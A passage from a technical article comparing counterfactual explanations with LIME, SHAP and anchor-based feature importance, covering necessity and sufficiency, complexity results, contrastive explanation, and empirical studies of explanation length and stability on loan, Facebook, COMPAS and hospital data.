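Necessity ($\alpha$) and sufficiency ($\beta$) are both calculated over a range of possible values for the other features. If all combinations of feature values are equally likely in the three-feature model, $x_1=1$ has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of ¾, while $x_2=1$ scores ½ on both.

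Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods look for features with high necessity, while LIME and SHAP focus on sufficiency. The lenders with warning signs make a good test of the claim about LIME and SHAP. With ten signs and all combinations equally likely, a single sign has these values:

| Lender refuses anyone with | Necessity $\alpha$ | Sufficiency $\beta$ | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
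| at least one sign | 1/512 | 1 | 1/10 |
| all ten signs | 1 | 1/512 | 1/10 |

Sufficiency differs by a factor of 512 between the two lenders, but the Shapley value is the same, so Shapley values cannot measure sufficiency in this sense.

The discrepancy comes from a subtraction. Mothilal and colleagues note that LIME estimates the difference between $\beta$ for the feature's actual value and $\beta$ for another value, and that Shapley values also involve a comparison with a baseline. Suppose the features are yes/no and independent, and the feature in question never pushes the output towards 0. Subtracting $\beta$ for the value 0 from $\beta$ for the value 1 leaves only the combinations in which the feature makes the difference. As a share of the combinations that give the output when the feature is present, these are $\alpha$. So

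$$\beta(1)-\beta(0)=\alpha\,\beta(1).$$

The difference equals necessity multiplied by sufficiency, which is 1/512 for both lenders. Shapley values weight the combinations differently, so they don't equal this product, but they mix necessity and sufficiency in a similar way.

The experiments also count against the claim. Mothilal and colleagues themselves found that features ranked higher by LIME and SHAP were generally more necessary, but even the top features scored very low on sufficiency. Ignatiev and colleagues compared SHAP with counterfactuals on two image-classification tasks. For each image, they took the pixels in the 100 smallest counterfactual sets and an equal number of SHAP's top-ranked pixels. The two groups overlapped by 40% on one task and 60% on the other, compared with about 8% and 5% expected by chance.

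Importance is not a measure of necessity either. In another example from Mothilal and colleagues, a model outputs 1 when $0.45x_1+0.1x_2\ge0.5$, and both features equal 1. Lowering $x_2$ to 0.49 changes the output. Yet SHAP gives $x_2$ an importance of zero when the reference values are the medians, because replacing $x_2$ with its median of 0.5 does not change the output.

The claim that counterfactuals identify necessary features also needs a qualification. It holds for a counterfactual with one feature but can fail for one with several. For the lender who refuses anyone with a warning sign, the counterfactual contains all ten signs, but no single sign was necessary for the refusal, because any one of them would have been enough.

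Anchors are a closer match for sufficiency. Ribeiro and his co-authors, who introduced LIME, proposed them as rules that keep the prediction the same with high probability when other features change. Suppose each feature that isn't held fixed is equally likely to take the applicant's value or the reference value. With her income fixed, she is still refused in 92% of combinations. With her income and card utilisation fixed, she is refused in 63 out of 64, or about 98%. A lender that required 95% would accept the pair as an anchor, although it isn't a sufficient set because the refusal doesn't hold in every combination. Ignatiev and colleagues class anchors with SHAP and LIME as heuristic methods, which give no formal guarantee about the model. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) gives a version of the duality for sets that preserve a decision with a chosen probability.

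### Sufficient sets are harder to find

A single altered case is enough to prove that a set of changes flips the decision. Proving that a set is sufficient means ruling out a flip for every combination of the other features. For models with yes/no features, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* shows how much difference this makes:

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
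|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest changes that flip the decision | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | polynomial | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |

The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains the problems that would be in NP if a program could solve any NP problem in a single step, and most computer scientists believe it is larger than NP. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient for a neural network's decision is coNP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for all NP problems. For a linear model, one only has to test whether the $k$ largest contributions are sufficient together. The refused applicant's loan amount is sufficient by itself, so it passes this test with $k=1$.

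A decision tree tests a series of features and ends each path with a decision. Finding a smallest sufficient set of features is hard even for trees, which people often regard as easy to understand. Finding counterfactuals is much easier. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can find all the irreducible ones in polynomial time. For each path to the other decision, the program takes as a candidate the features on which the case departs from that path. It then discards any candidate that contains a smaller one.

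The same asymmetry appears in methods that use a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Ignatiev and colleagues report that the number of solver calls needed to find one counterfactual set grows with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas the known methods for finding one minimal sufficient set need a number of calls that grows at least in proportion to the number of features in the worst case. They knew of no way to list all the sufficient sets without using the counterfactuals. The duality makes this indirect method possible, and *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that it is often faster than searching directly for a smallest sufficient set, even though finding the smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard.

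### Five types of counterfactual

Counterfactuals can concern either what was necessary for the decision or what would have been enough to change it. Amgoud and Cooper list nine conditions, or axioms, that a method for producing counterfactuals might satisfy, prove which are compatible, and find that the compatible ones lead to five types of explanation. "Necessary reasons" are facts about the case whose absence would have changed the decision, while "sufficient reasons" are facts whose presence would have changed it. The term "sufficient reasons" is confusing because other researchers use it for the sufficient sets discussed above, which keep the decision the same.

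| Type | Example from the program that picks an outing |
|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | The program never picks the beach unless the day is hot. |
| Local necessary reason | On a mild day with a climber it picks the mountain. At any other temperature it would have taken the climber elsewhere. |
| Global sufficient reason | A freezing day and a friend who likes skiing always rule out the cinema. |
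| Sceptical sufficient reason | On a freezing day with a reader it picks the cinema. A hot day would have ruled that out, whatever the friend liked. |
| Credulous sufficient reason | On the same freezing day, a friend who liked skiing would have changed the decision. On a mild day, the program takes a skier to the cinema too. |

Nearly all existing methods, including that of Wachter and colleagues, produce credulous sufficient reasons, which always exist because some other input always gets a different decision. Necessary reasons may not exist. On the freezing day with the reader, for example, replacing "freezing" with "hot" changes the decision but replacing it with "mild" does not, and no other part of the case changes the decision for every replacement value. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can return an explanation for every case and also guarantee that changing the facts it lists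 will change the decision, whatever the new values are.

They therefore criticise counterfactual sets like those of Ignatiev and colleagues for listing features without saying which new values would work. A user who learns only that the temperature could have changed the outing might try a mild day. The loan model avoids this problem because each set comes with the reference applicant's values. Amgoud and Cooper suggest that necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, since one short statement covers every replacement value. They base this on general findings that people prefer concise explanations, but did not test it with users.

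### Why this rather than that

Many philosophers hold that a why-question always has a contrast, even if the person asking leaves it unstated. In 1990 Peter Lipton proposed that explaining why P happened rather than Q means citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) applies this idea to artificial intelligence. If a program labels a picture as a crow and somebody asks why it did not choose a magpie, citing the beak and feathers does not answer the question, because magpies have them too. The answer has to mention a difference, such as the magpie's white colouring.

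Another of Miller's examples shows that a feature can be necessary for a decision and still explain it poorly. A simple program labels an animal as a bee if it has six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes but no stinger and only two wings. With a different number of legs, the bee would get the label "unknown", so its six legs were necessary for the label "bee". But only the stinger and the number of wings explain why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly".

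Dennis Temple objected in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" means the same as "why P and not Q?", so contrastive questions need no separate theory. Lipton replied that answering the reworded question requires a full explanation of both parts, which people usually don't want. Miller supports Lipton, noting that someone who knew only how many wings an animal had could explain why it was a bee rather than a fly, but could not fully explain why it was a bee.

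When only two decisions are possible, a counterfactual has an obvious contrast between refusing the loan and granting it. An importance explanation instead contrasts the applicant with a reference applicant. Her eight numbers account for the difference between her score of 3.0 and the reference applicant's score of -1.0. Miller distinguishes questions about an imagined alternative from questions about why two actual cases turned out differently. The importance explanation resembles an answer to the second kind of question, though a reference applicant made up of averages may not match any real person.

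Miller also warns that a counterfactual is not automatically a contrastive explanation, because most methods present the altered case without explicitly using the difference between the two outcomes. *Why This and Not That* (2025) similarly distinguishes asking "why P, but not Q?" from finding a condition under which Q would have happened.

Overdetermined outcomes, which have more than one sufficient cause, are a problem for any account based on what would have made a difference. If each of an applicant's ten warning signs is enough for a refusal, none of them counts as a cause under a test that changes one feature at a time. The permissive definition used by Mothilal and colleagues counts each sign as a cause, because it allows the other nine to be removed first. Miller uses a later version of Halpern's definition that keeps the other features at their actual values, so only the ten signs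 together are a cause, and each sign is a part of it.

Irreducible counterfactuals agree with the later version. They give an answer in overdetermined cases, but a user who sees a list of ten signs could easily think all ten were needed for the refusal. The sufficient sets would correct this, since each contains a single sign that was enough on its own.

The refused applicant's case is also overdetermined, because her loan amount is sufficient for a refusal by itself, and so are her income and credit history together. These two sets have no feature in common, so every counterfactual must change at least one feature from each, and changing only one feature cannot get her the loan. The counterfactual {loan amount, income} does not show her that her loan amount alone was enough for a refusal and her income alone was not.

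## How short are these explanations in practice?

In the invented loan model, the applicant's counterfactual has two features and her importance list has eight. Studies of real data from 2020 to 2024 found that counterfactuals typically had one to four features, even for models with many thousands of possible inputs. But some cases needed more than 30 features, and some well-known search methods changed every feature they could.

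### Text and behavioural data

In 2020 Ramon and colleagues compared three search methods on 13 datasets. Ten record behaviour, such as the films people watched, and three contain text. A feature is active in a case if its value is not zero. For example, the feature for a film is active if the user has watched it. The largest dataset has 190,991 possible features, but only a few are active in a single case. The average number of active features per case ranged from 2, for the photo site Flickr, to 229, for the dating site LibimSeTi.

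The researchers trained a linear and a non-linear model on each dataset and explained only positive classifications. All three methods set active features to zero until the class changes. A search failed if it needed more than 30 features or more than five minutes.

The search program SEDC stopped at the first explanation it found, or without one after extending 50 combinations of features. LIME-C and SHAP-C made 5,000 altered copies of each case to rank its active features, then removed the features in that order. They stopped without an explanation if the next feature had a negative coefficient. With a non-linear model, they can remove a feature that did not have to be removed to change the decision, so their explanations are not always irreducible.

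The table gives results for six of the non-linear models. Where the three methods had different medians, it shows the range.

| Dataset | Average active features | Median counterfactual | Median with random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Airline (text) | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 63 | 1 | 8 |
| Facebook | 85 | 4–4.5 | 9.5 |
| MovieLens 1M | 153 | 3 | 7 |
| LibimSeTi | 227 | 2.5–3 | 22 |

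Across all 13 datasets and both kinds of model, the median explanation length for the three methods ranged from 1 to 4.5 features, and the methods never differed by more than one feature. Random removal, which picked features by chance and kept those that lowered the score, reached a median of 30 for the linear LibimSeTi model, where the other methods needed 3.

The number of active features is a poor predictor of counterfactual length. LibimSeTi users had more than twice as many active features as Facebook users, but their counterfactuals were shorter. As in the loan model, length depends on the margin and on how concentrated the evidence is.

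The medians make counterfactuals look shorter than they are. Some explanations are far longer than the median. For the non-linear Facebook model, a quarter of SEDC's explanations had more than 13 features. The medians also cover only the cases that every method solved, which excludes many of the hardest.

| Share of cases without an explanation, averaged over the 13 datasets | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
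|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Non-linear models | 11.3% | 7.3% | 9.4% |

Flickr accounts for much of the non-linear failure rate. All three methods failed on 71% of its cases, and without Flickr their average failure rates would fall to 6.3%, 2.0% and 4.2%. The model probably still predicted the positive class for these users after every feature was removed, in which case no counterfactual that works by removing evidence exists. The limit of 30 features can hardly be the cause, because these users had only three active features on average.

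Other cases do seem to need long explanations. With a linear model, SEDC finds a shortest set, yet it still failed on 4.3% of LibimSeTi cases. The users in those cases probably needed more than 30 removals.

SEDC's other failures came from how it searches. In some non-linear models, removing any one feature leaves the score unchanged, as with the two duplicate features described earlier. SEDC then picks a feature at random, and a few bad picks can use up its 50 attempts. For the non-linear Facebook model, SEDC failed on 30% of cases, while LIME-C failed on 6%.

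SHAP-C failed on 25% of cases in a fraud dataset with the non-linear model. All its coefficients were zero in those cases, so it had no ranking to follow. With 7,000 altered copies instead of 5,000, the success rate rose to as high as 100%. Ramon and colleagues suspect that the sampling caused the failures. SHAP's default penalty, which pushes small coefficients to zero, may also have contributed. They describe SHAP-C as working without the penalty, but report leaving it on in the experiments.

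### Facebook Likes and unstable importance lists

Showing users just the top of an importance list works only if the firm knows which entries belong there. Fernández-Loría and colleagues tested this with their model for finding Facebook users over 50. Their data covered 587,745 people in the United States and the pages that at least 1,000 of them had Liked. The hypothetical firm advertises to the 1% of users whom the model ranks as most likely to be over 50.

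The user with 64 Likes was in fact 34 years old. The researchers ran SHAP five times on the decision to target him. Each run sampled 4,100 of the $2^{64}$ possible combinations of his Likes, which is more than the software's default.

| Run | Most important page | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elvis Presley | Bruce Springsteen | Paul McCartney |
| 2 | Paul McCartney | William Shakespeare | Brain Pickings |
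| 3 | Paul McCartney | Neil Young | The Hobbit |
| 4 | Paul McCartney | Elvis Presley | Leonard Cohen |
| 5 | Elvis Presley | Paul McCartney | Bruce Springsteen |

Eight pages appear in these five lists, but only Paul McCartney appears in all of them. The top three did not become stable until the researchers used eight times as many samples, which raised the time for each run from 3 seconds to 21.

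The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second, and it gives the same answer every time because it involves no sampling. His five one-page counterfactuals were Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen and Brain Pickings. Each of these pages also appears in at least one of the SHAP lists. The importance values in those lists range only from 0.13 to 0.18, so small sampling errors can reorder the pages.

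The researchers then took 500 random users whom the firm would target, ran SHAP five times for each, and counted the pages that ranked in the top three every time. This count fell as the number of pages a user had Liked rose, and was usually one for users with the most Likes. Those users also had longer counterfactuals, though still short relative to their number of Likes. Finding one counterfactual for each of the 500 users took about 15 seconds in total, while the SHAP runs took about an hour.

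The shortest counterfactual may not be the most useful one. One user's first explanation consisted of two fairly obscure pages, with 1,353 and 2,248 Likes. When the researchers changed the search to favour popular pages, it returned four that more people would recognise: Pink Floyd, *Dancing With The Stars*, *The Ellen DeGeneres Show* and *American Idol*.

### The Sparse Explanation Value for tabular data

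Tabular data, such as loan applications and medical records, usually have far fewer features than text, but most of those features are active in every case. Fernández-Loría and colleagues used 12 features from the Lending Club data and listed every counterfactual for one refused loan. Of the six counterfactuals, one had a single feature, four had two and one had three.

For larger comparisons, Sun and colleagues introduced the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*. It has two forms. SEV⁻ is the measure described earlier, the length of the shortest irreducible counterfactual. SEV⁺ starts from the reference case and is the smallest number of features that must take the case's own values to produce the decision. With $v(S)$ again as the score when only the features in $S$ have the case's values, $N$ as the set of all features and $t$ as the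 threshold,

$$\mathrm{SEV}^-=\min\{|N\setminus S|:\;v(S)\le t\},\qquad \mathrm{SEV}^+=\min\{|S|:\;v(S)>t\}.$$

The refused loan applicant has an SEV⁻ of 2. Her SEV⁺ is 1, because the reference applicant would score 1.0 with her loan amount alone, and the lender would refuse him. The lender would also refuse him with her income alone, which would give him a score of 0.2. But her income is not a sufficient set, because her savings and years in the job could outweigh it. SEV⁺ can therefore be smaller than the smallest sufficient set, but it is never larger.

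Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, measured SEV⁻ on seven datasets. The table combines their results with the SEV⁺ figures from the earlier paper. Both papers used two versions of logistic regression, a neural network and a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each range in the table covers the averages for these models.

| Dataset and outcome | Features | Average SEV⁻ | Average SEV⁺ |
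|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | 14 | 1.1–1.3 | 2.0–3.0 |
| COMPAS: reoffending | 7 | 1.2–1.4 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Diabetes: return to hospital | 33 | 1.4–1.7 | 1.0 |
| FICO: late payment | 23 | 2.5–3.6 | 1.0–1.3 |
| German Credit: default | 20 | 1.3–1.6 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Headline: sharing a news story | 12 | 1.8–2.0 | not measured |
| MIMIC-III: death in hospital | 14 | 1.2 | 4.3–5.3 |

The SEV⁺ figure for Diabetes covers only logistic regression. The earlier paper's results for the other two Diabetes models are identical to its FICO results, which looks like a copying error.

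FICO has the longest counterfactuals and MIMIC-III has the highest SEV⁺. The loan model suggests why the two measures can differ. The applicant is 3.0 points above the threshold and the reference applicant is only 1.0 below it, so it takes more to get her the loan than to have him refused. FICO is probably similar. In MIMIC-III most patients survive, so the reference patient is probably far below the threshold, while many patients predicted to die are probably only just above it.

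The averages would be higher if some features could not change. When Sun and colleagues repeated the test on COMPAS with age and sex fixed, 34% of cases had no counterfactual. The average SEV⁻ rose to 3.2, but only because the researchers counted each of these cases as seven, the number of features in the model. Among people who still had a counterfactual, the average works out at about 1.2, so their explanations were hardly longer than before.

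On a COMPAS model built from boosted trees, LIME-C and SHAP-C each changed about half of the seven features on average, whereas the shortest counterfactuals changed just over one. Importance rankings had led to nearly the shortest counterfactuals on text and behavioural data, but they did not on this model. A long result from either method is therefore weak evidence that the decision needs a long explanation.

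### Training models to have shorter explanations

Developers can lower both forms of SEV during training. All-Opt⁻, described earlier, penalises the model when no single replacement flips a decision. All-Opt⁺ penalises the model when no single feature of the case, copied into the reference case, would give the reference case the same decision.

For linear models, Sun and colleagues also offer a method based on geometry, called Vol-Opt. If the reference case has a score of $g$ relative to the threshold and feature $j$ has weight $\beta_j$, the feature can produce the decision alone once it differs from its reference value by more than $|g/\beta_j|$ in the unfavourable direction. In the loan model, $g$ is -1.0 and the weight on loan amount is 0.2 per £1,000, so the reference applicant would be refused if he asked for over £5,000 more. Cases with an SEV⁺ of 2 or more are those in which no feature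 passes its own limit. They fill part of a box with sides $|g/\beta_j|$, and their volume is proportional to

$$\prod_{j}\left|\frac{g}{\beta_j}\right| .$$

Vol-Opt shrinks this product while keeping the model accurate. One way to shrink it is to move the reference case closer to the threshold, which shortens explanations because an ordinary applicant is then closer to being refused.

On the Adult data, both All-Opt⁺ and Vol-Opt brought the average SEV⁺ of a logistic regression down from about 2.3 to between 1.0 and 1.1. All-Opt⁻ had these effects:

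| Data and model | Average SEV⁻ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 1.18 → 1.03 | 85% → 84% |
| MIMIC-III, logistic regression | 1.16 → 1.06 | 89% → 89% |
| FICO, logistic regression | 2.76 → 1.14 | 71% → 68% |
| FICO, boosted trees | 3.58 → 1.84 | 73% → 69% |
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 1.53 → 1.00 | 62% → 56% |

Sun and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible, which is fair for Adult and MIMIC-III. On Diabetes, however, accuracy fell by six percentage points for explanations that were half a feature shorter. On FICO, where explanations shortened the most, accuracy fell by three or four points.

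Decision trees can give shorter explanations. If the last test on a path leads to two leaves with different decisions, changing the feature in that test is enough to flip the decision. For trees, *Improving Decision Sparsity* takes each leaf with the other decision as a possible reference. Its method TOpt lists all small trees with nearly the best accuracy and picks the one with the lowest average SEV⁻. The average reached 1.00 without loss of accuracy, meaning that each decision could be flipped by changing one feature.

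### Methods that search for a nearby input

SEV⁻ counts features directly. Most counterfactual methods instead look for a nearby input and count the changed features afterwards. *Improving Decision Sparsity* compares four of them on logistic regression models:

- Growing Spheres tries random inputs at increasing distances from the case until one gets the other decision.
- DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, looks for several different counterfactuals and then restores as many features as it can to their original values.
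- REVISE searches a compressed representation of the data, to keep the new input realistic.
- The method of Wachter and her co-authors is the nearest-input search from the first section.

| Features changed on average | Adult | COMPAS | Diabetes | FICO | German Credit | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the data | 14 | 7 | 33 | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Growing Spheres | 14 | 7 | 33 | 23 | 20 | 14 |
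| REVISE | 12.1 | 5.5 | 15.8 | 23 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Wachter | 6 | 5 | 12 | 23 | 6 | 12 |
| DiCE | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| SEV⁻ | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The seventh dataset, Headline, had similar results, but the paper reports 18 changed features for Growing Spheres even though it lists at most 17 features in the data.

Growing Spheres changed every feature in all six datasets because it searches random nearby inputs, which almost never match the case exactly on any numerical feature.

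The Wachter row is more surprising, because that method's recommended distance should concentrate the change in few features. On COMPAS it changed five features, the number of ages and counts in the data, and on MIMIC-III it changed twelve, the number of numerical features. The search seems to have moved every number slightly. The largest change in each case averaged only 0.01, on features scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. A program that adjusts values in small steps rarely returns a feature to exactly its starting value, and any difference counts as a change. It is also hard to see how such tiny changes could flip a typical decision, so this row should be read with caution.

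The comparison also favours SEV⁻ because, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, the competing methods were not designed to change few features. SEV⁻ can change a feature by a large amount because it always moves it to the reference value. On Adult, the largest change averaged 22.6 for SEV⁻ and 0.8 for DiCE. An explanation with one very large change is shorter than one with two small changes, but may be less useful to the person.

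A short explanation can also be absurd. For one defendant whom a COMPAS model predicted would reoffend, DiCE changed only the number of juvenile crimes, raising it from one to five. With that change, the model would have classified him as unlikely to reoffend. Sun and colleagues point out that DiCE can return any input that gets the other decision, including very unusual ones. The SEV⁻ explanation also changed only one feature, but it reduced his prior offences from two to one.

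Ruling out such results can make explanations longer. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, count changed features with the same measure,

$$S(x,x')=\sum_{p=1}^{d}\mathbf{1}\left(x_p\neq x'_p\right),$$

which adds 1 for every feature that differs between the original input $x$ and the new one $x'$. Their method minimises this count together with the distance, a penalty for unusual inputs and penalties for breaking causal rules. One rule for the Adult data is that anyone who gains more education must also become older. A counterfactual that would have changed only education must then change age as well, so its length doubles from one to two.

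Counting features works less well for images because a single pixel means nothing to a person, and doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixels without adding anything to the picture. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend SEV for tabular data in which each feature is meaningful.

### Importance lists and counterfactuals side by side

A complete importance list has at most one entry for each active feature, and fewer if the model ignores some of them. Sun and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset with a penalty that set 88% of its weights to zero. The 14 original features had become 107 columns, so only about 13 columns could have nonzero importance.

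Users rarely see a complete list of feature importances. The standard charts in the LIME and SHAP software show ten features by default, and the imaginary Facebook advertiser showed three. A list of ten is longer than most of the counterfactuals measured in these studies, but shorter than the SEDC explanations for a quarter of the Facebook users, which had more than 13 features.

| Data | Features per case | Features in the counterfactual | Complete importance list |
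|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 3 datasets (Ramon and colleagues) | 8–68 words | 1–2 (medians) | up to 8–68 |
| Behaviour, 10 datasets (Ramon and colleagues) | 2–229 | 1–4.5 (medians) | up to 2–229 |
| One Facebook user (Fernández-Loría and colleagues) | 64 Likes | 1 | up to 64 |
| Tabular, 7 datasets, SEV⁻ (Sun and colleagues) | 7–33 | 1.1–3.6 (averages) | up to 7–33 |
| Tabular, 7 datasets, DiCE (Sun and colleagues) | 7–33 | 2.2–6.5 (averages) | up to 7–33 |
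| The refused loan applicant | 8 | 2 | 8 |

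## Do the most important features change the decision?

In the loan model, the importance list and the counterfactuals emphasize the same features. The loan amount has the largest importance number and is in all three of the applicant's irreducible sets, while the two features with negative numbers are in none. In any linear model, if a counterfactual exists, the feature that contributes most to the decision is in a shortest one, because the greedy rule selects that feature first.

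This is not guaranteed when a model's features interact. Fernández-Loría and colleagues built three small models to show what can go wrong. Each model has three yes/no features, all equal to 1 in the case being explained and 0 in the reference, and makes a positive decision when its score is at least 1.

### Three small models

The first model has the score

$$x_1+x_2+10x_1x_3+10x_2x_3,$$

which is 22 in the case at hand. The table shows how much each feature adds to the score in each of the six possible orders.

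| Order | $x_1$ adds | $x_2$ adds | $x_3$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| $x_1,x_3,x_2$ | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| $x_2,x_1,x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| $x_2,x_3,x_1$ | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| $x_3,x_1,x_2$ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| $x_3,x_2,x_1$ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The third feature, $x_3$, has the largest Shapley value because it multiplies the effect of the other two, but it cannot affect the decision. If $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, the score reaches 1 without $x_3$. If both are absent, the score is 0 with or without $x_3$. The only counterfactual is $\{x_1,x_2\}$.

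One remedy is to calculate Shapley values for the decision instead of the score, counting a positive decision as 1 and a negative one as 0. This correctly gives the third feature 0 and the other two features ½ each in this model, but it is not enough for the other two models.

The second model has the score $x_1x_2$, so it requires both features, whereas either was enough in the first. The third has the score

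$$x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2-x_1x_3-x_2x_3+3x_1x_2x_3 .$$

The decision is positive if all three features are present, or if only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ is present. In this case all three are present, and removing any one of them makes the decision negative.

The next table shows the same calculation for all three models' decisions. Each cell lists what $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ add, in that order.

| Order | First model | Second model | Third model |
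|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, -1, 1 |
| $x_1,x_3,x_2$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, -1 |
| $x_2,x_1,x_3$ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | -1, 1, 1 |
| $x_2,x_3,x_1$ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, -1 |
| $x_3,x_1,x_2$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| $x_3,x_2,x_1$ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Counterfactuals | $\{x_1,x_2\}$ | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$ | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$, $\{x_3\}$ |

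The three models have identical feature importances, but each has a different set of counterfactuals. The first two work like the lenders who refuse anyone with "any" or "all" of the warning signs, except with two signs instead of ten. In the third, changing a feature with an importance of zero can be enough to flip the decision.

### What the average hides

To find out whether a feature can flip the decision alone, a user needs only the change in the decision when that feature is removed from the complete case, which is $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$ in the notation of the Shapley formula. This change enters the average only through the orders in which feature $i$ comes last, which are $1/d$ of all orders. In the third model, $x_3$ comes last in two of the six orders and adds 1 each time, but it comes second in two others and subtracts 1 each time, so these contributions cancel. With 222 features,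 as in a hospital model discussed below, a given feature comes last in less than half a percent of the orders.

In the other orders, some of the remaining features have already returned to their reference values. These orders are relevant to larger counterfactuals, but the average merges them into one number. Fernández-Loría and colleagues ask why an average over orders should be relevant to a decision, since any single combination of features does not have to behave like the average. A counterfactual method can instead return several explanations, each for one specific combination.

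The failures arise under different conditions. The first two decision rules can be confused even when the features don't interact in the score, because a score of $x_1+x_2$ produces one rule with a threshold of 1 and the other with a threshold of 2. The effect of $x_3$ in the third model can be missed only because $x_3$ pushes towards the decision in some combinations and against it in others. A feature that only ever pushes one way has an average of zero only if it never has any effect.

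Calculating importance for the decision instead of the score can also create a new discrepancy. Suppose someone has the refused applicant's low income but otherwise matches the reference applicant. He would score 0.2, and the lender would refuse him. If he also had her years in the job, he would score -0.2 and get the loan. Years in the job therefore turns some refusals into loans and never does the reverse, so its Shapley value for the refusal is negative. But her own refusal doesn't depend on this feature, since replacing it only raises her score, and no irreducible counterfactual includes it.

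### Tests on loans and incomes

Two of the refused Lending Club applications that Fernández-Loría and colleagues studied had the same most important features according to SHAP, but their counterfactuals differed more than a user might expect. One application had six counterfactuals and the other had fifteen, and the only one they shared was changing the loan amount alone. Raising the income to the average was enough to change the decision for one applicant, but for the other it worked only when combined with at least one further change.

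Mothilal and colleagues measured how often top-ranked features can change decisions. They used versions of Adult and LendingClub with eight features each, and German Credit with its full 20. For 200 test cases from each dataset, they ranked the features with LIME and SHAP. They then asked two counterfactual methods, DiCE and Wachter's nearest-input search, for between one and eight different counterfactuals per case, under two kinds of restriction:

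- For necessity, the search could change only the feature ranked first, second or third. The measure is the share of the requested counterfactuals that it found.
- For sufficiency, the search had to keep that feature fixed and could change all the others. The measure is how far the success rate fell compared with an unrestricted search.

On German Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and necessity was often below 30%. A search that could change any feature except the top three almost always found a counterfactual. The pattern on Adult was similar but weaker. Even changing all of the top three did not always produce a counterfactual.

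LendingClub was the exception because one feature dominated, the grade that the company gives each loan. LIME ranked it first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual, but its necessity fell quickly when the researchers asked for more. When they asked DiCE for more than four counterfactuals, the features outside the top three did better.

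Two details of the design make the top features look weaker than they are. On German Credit, the comparison is between one feature and seventeen others, which together have many more ways to reach the other decision. The necessity measure also counts only distinct counterfactuals, and a yes/no feature has just one other value. If the researchers ask for eight counterfactuals, such a feature cannot score above one eighth, even if changing it always changes the decision. The loan grade has seven levels, so it cannot score above six eighths. This limit doesn't apply when the researchers ask for a single counterfactual, and even then the most important feature often cannot change the decision alone.

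Sufficiency was close to zero on Adult and German Credit. With any one of the top three features fixed, DiCE and Wachter's method still found almost all the counterfactuals requested. On LendingClub, fixing the loan grade lowered DiCE's success rate by less than 20 percentage points. Sufficiency was higher there for Wachter's method, but only because it had difficulty finding several different counterfactuals at all. This half of the test is less informative, because low sufficiency is expected when one feature is fixed and seven or nineteen others can change.

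Higher-ranked features were still usually more necessary than lower-ranked ones, except for LIME's second feature on Adult, which for most people was education.

### A hospital model with 222 features

Mothilal and colleagues repeated the test on a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. The network uses 9 demographic features, 200 yes/no features for complaints such as chest pain, and 13 features recorded at triage, when a nurse first assesses the patient. They trained it on about 252,000 records and explained its predictions for 200 patients.

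The features that SHAP ranked higher were again more necessary, but this was not true for LIME. Changing only LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing only its first or second. This was because LIME ranked the Emergency Severity Index, an urgency grade that the nurse assigns, third for about 26% of patients, although changing it often changed the prediction.

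None of the top three features was sufficient on its own for the classifier's decision. DiCE always found a counterfactual when the researchers asked for one per patient, even with a top feature fixed. When they asked for eight per patient, it found 68% of the number requested, whether or not it could change the top feature.

The importance scores from LIME and SHAP also had almost no correlation with each other. The choice of method could affect a judgement about fairness. On average, LIME ranked demographic features low, so an analyst who used only LIME might conclude that the model hardly depends on them, but SHAP and counterfactuals both showed that changing them could alter predictions.

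### A donation mailing

The donation case from Fernández-Loría and colleagues roughly resembles the third small model. An American veterans' organisation had to choose which households to ask for money by letter. The researchers trained one boosted-tree model to predict whether a household would donate, and another to predict how much it would give if it did. Their simulated system multiplied the two predictions to get each household's expected donation, then selected the 5% of households with the highest figures to receive letters.

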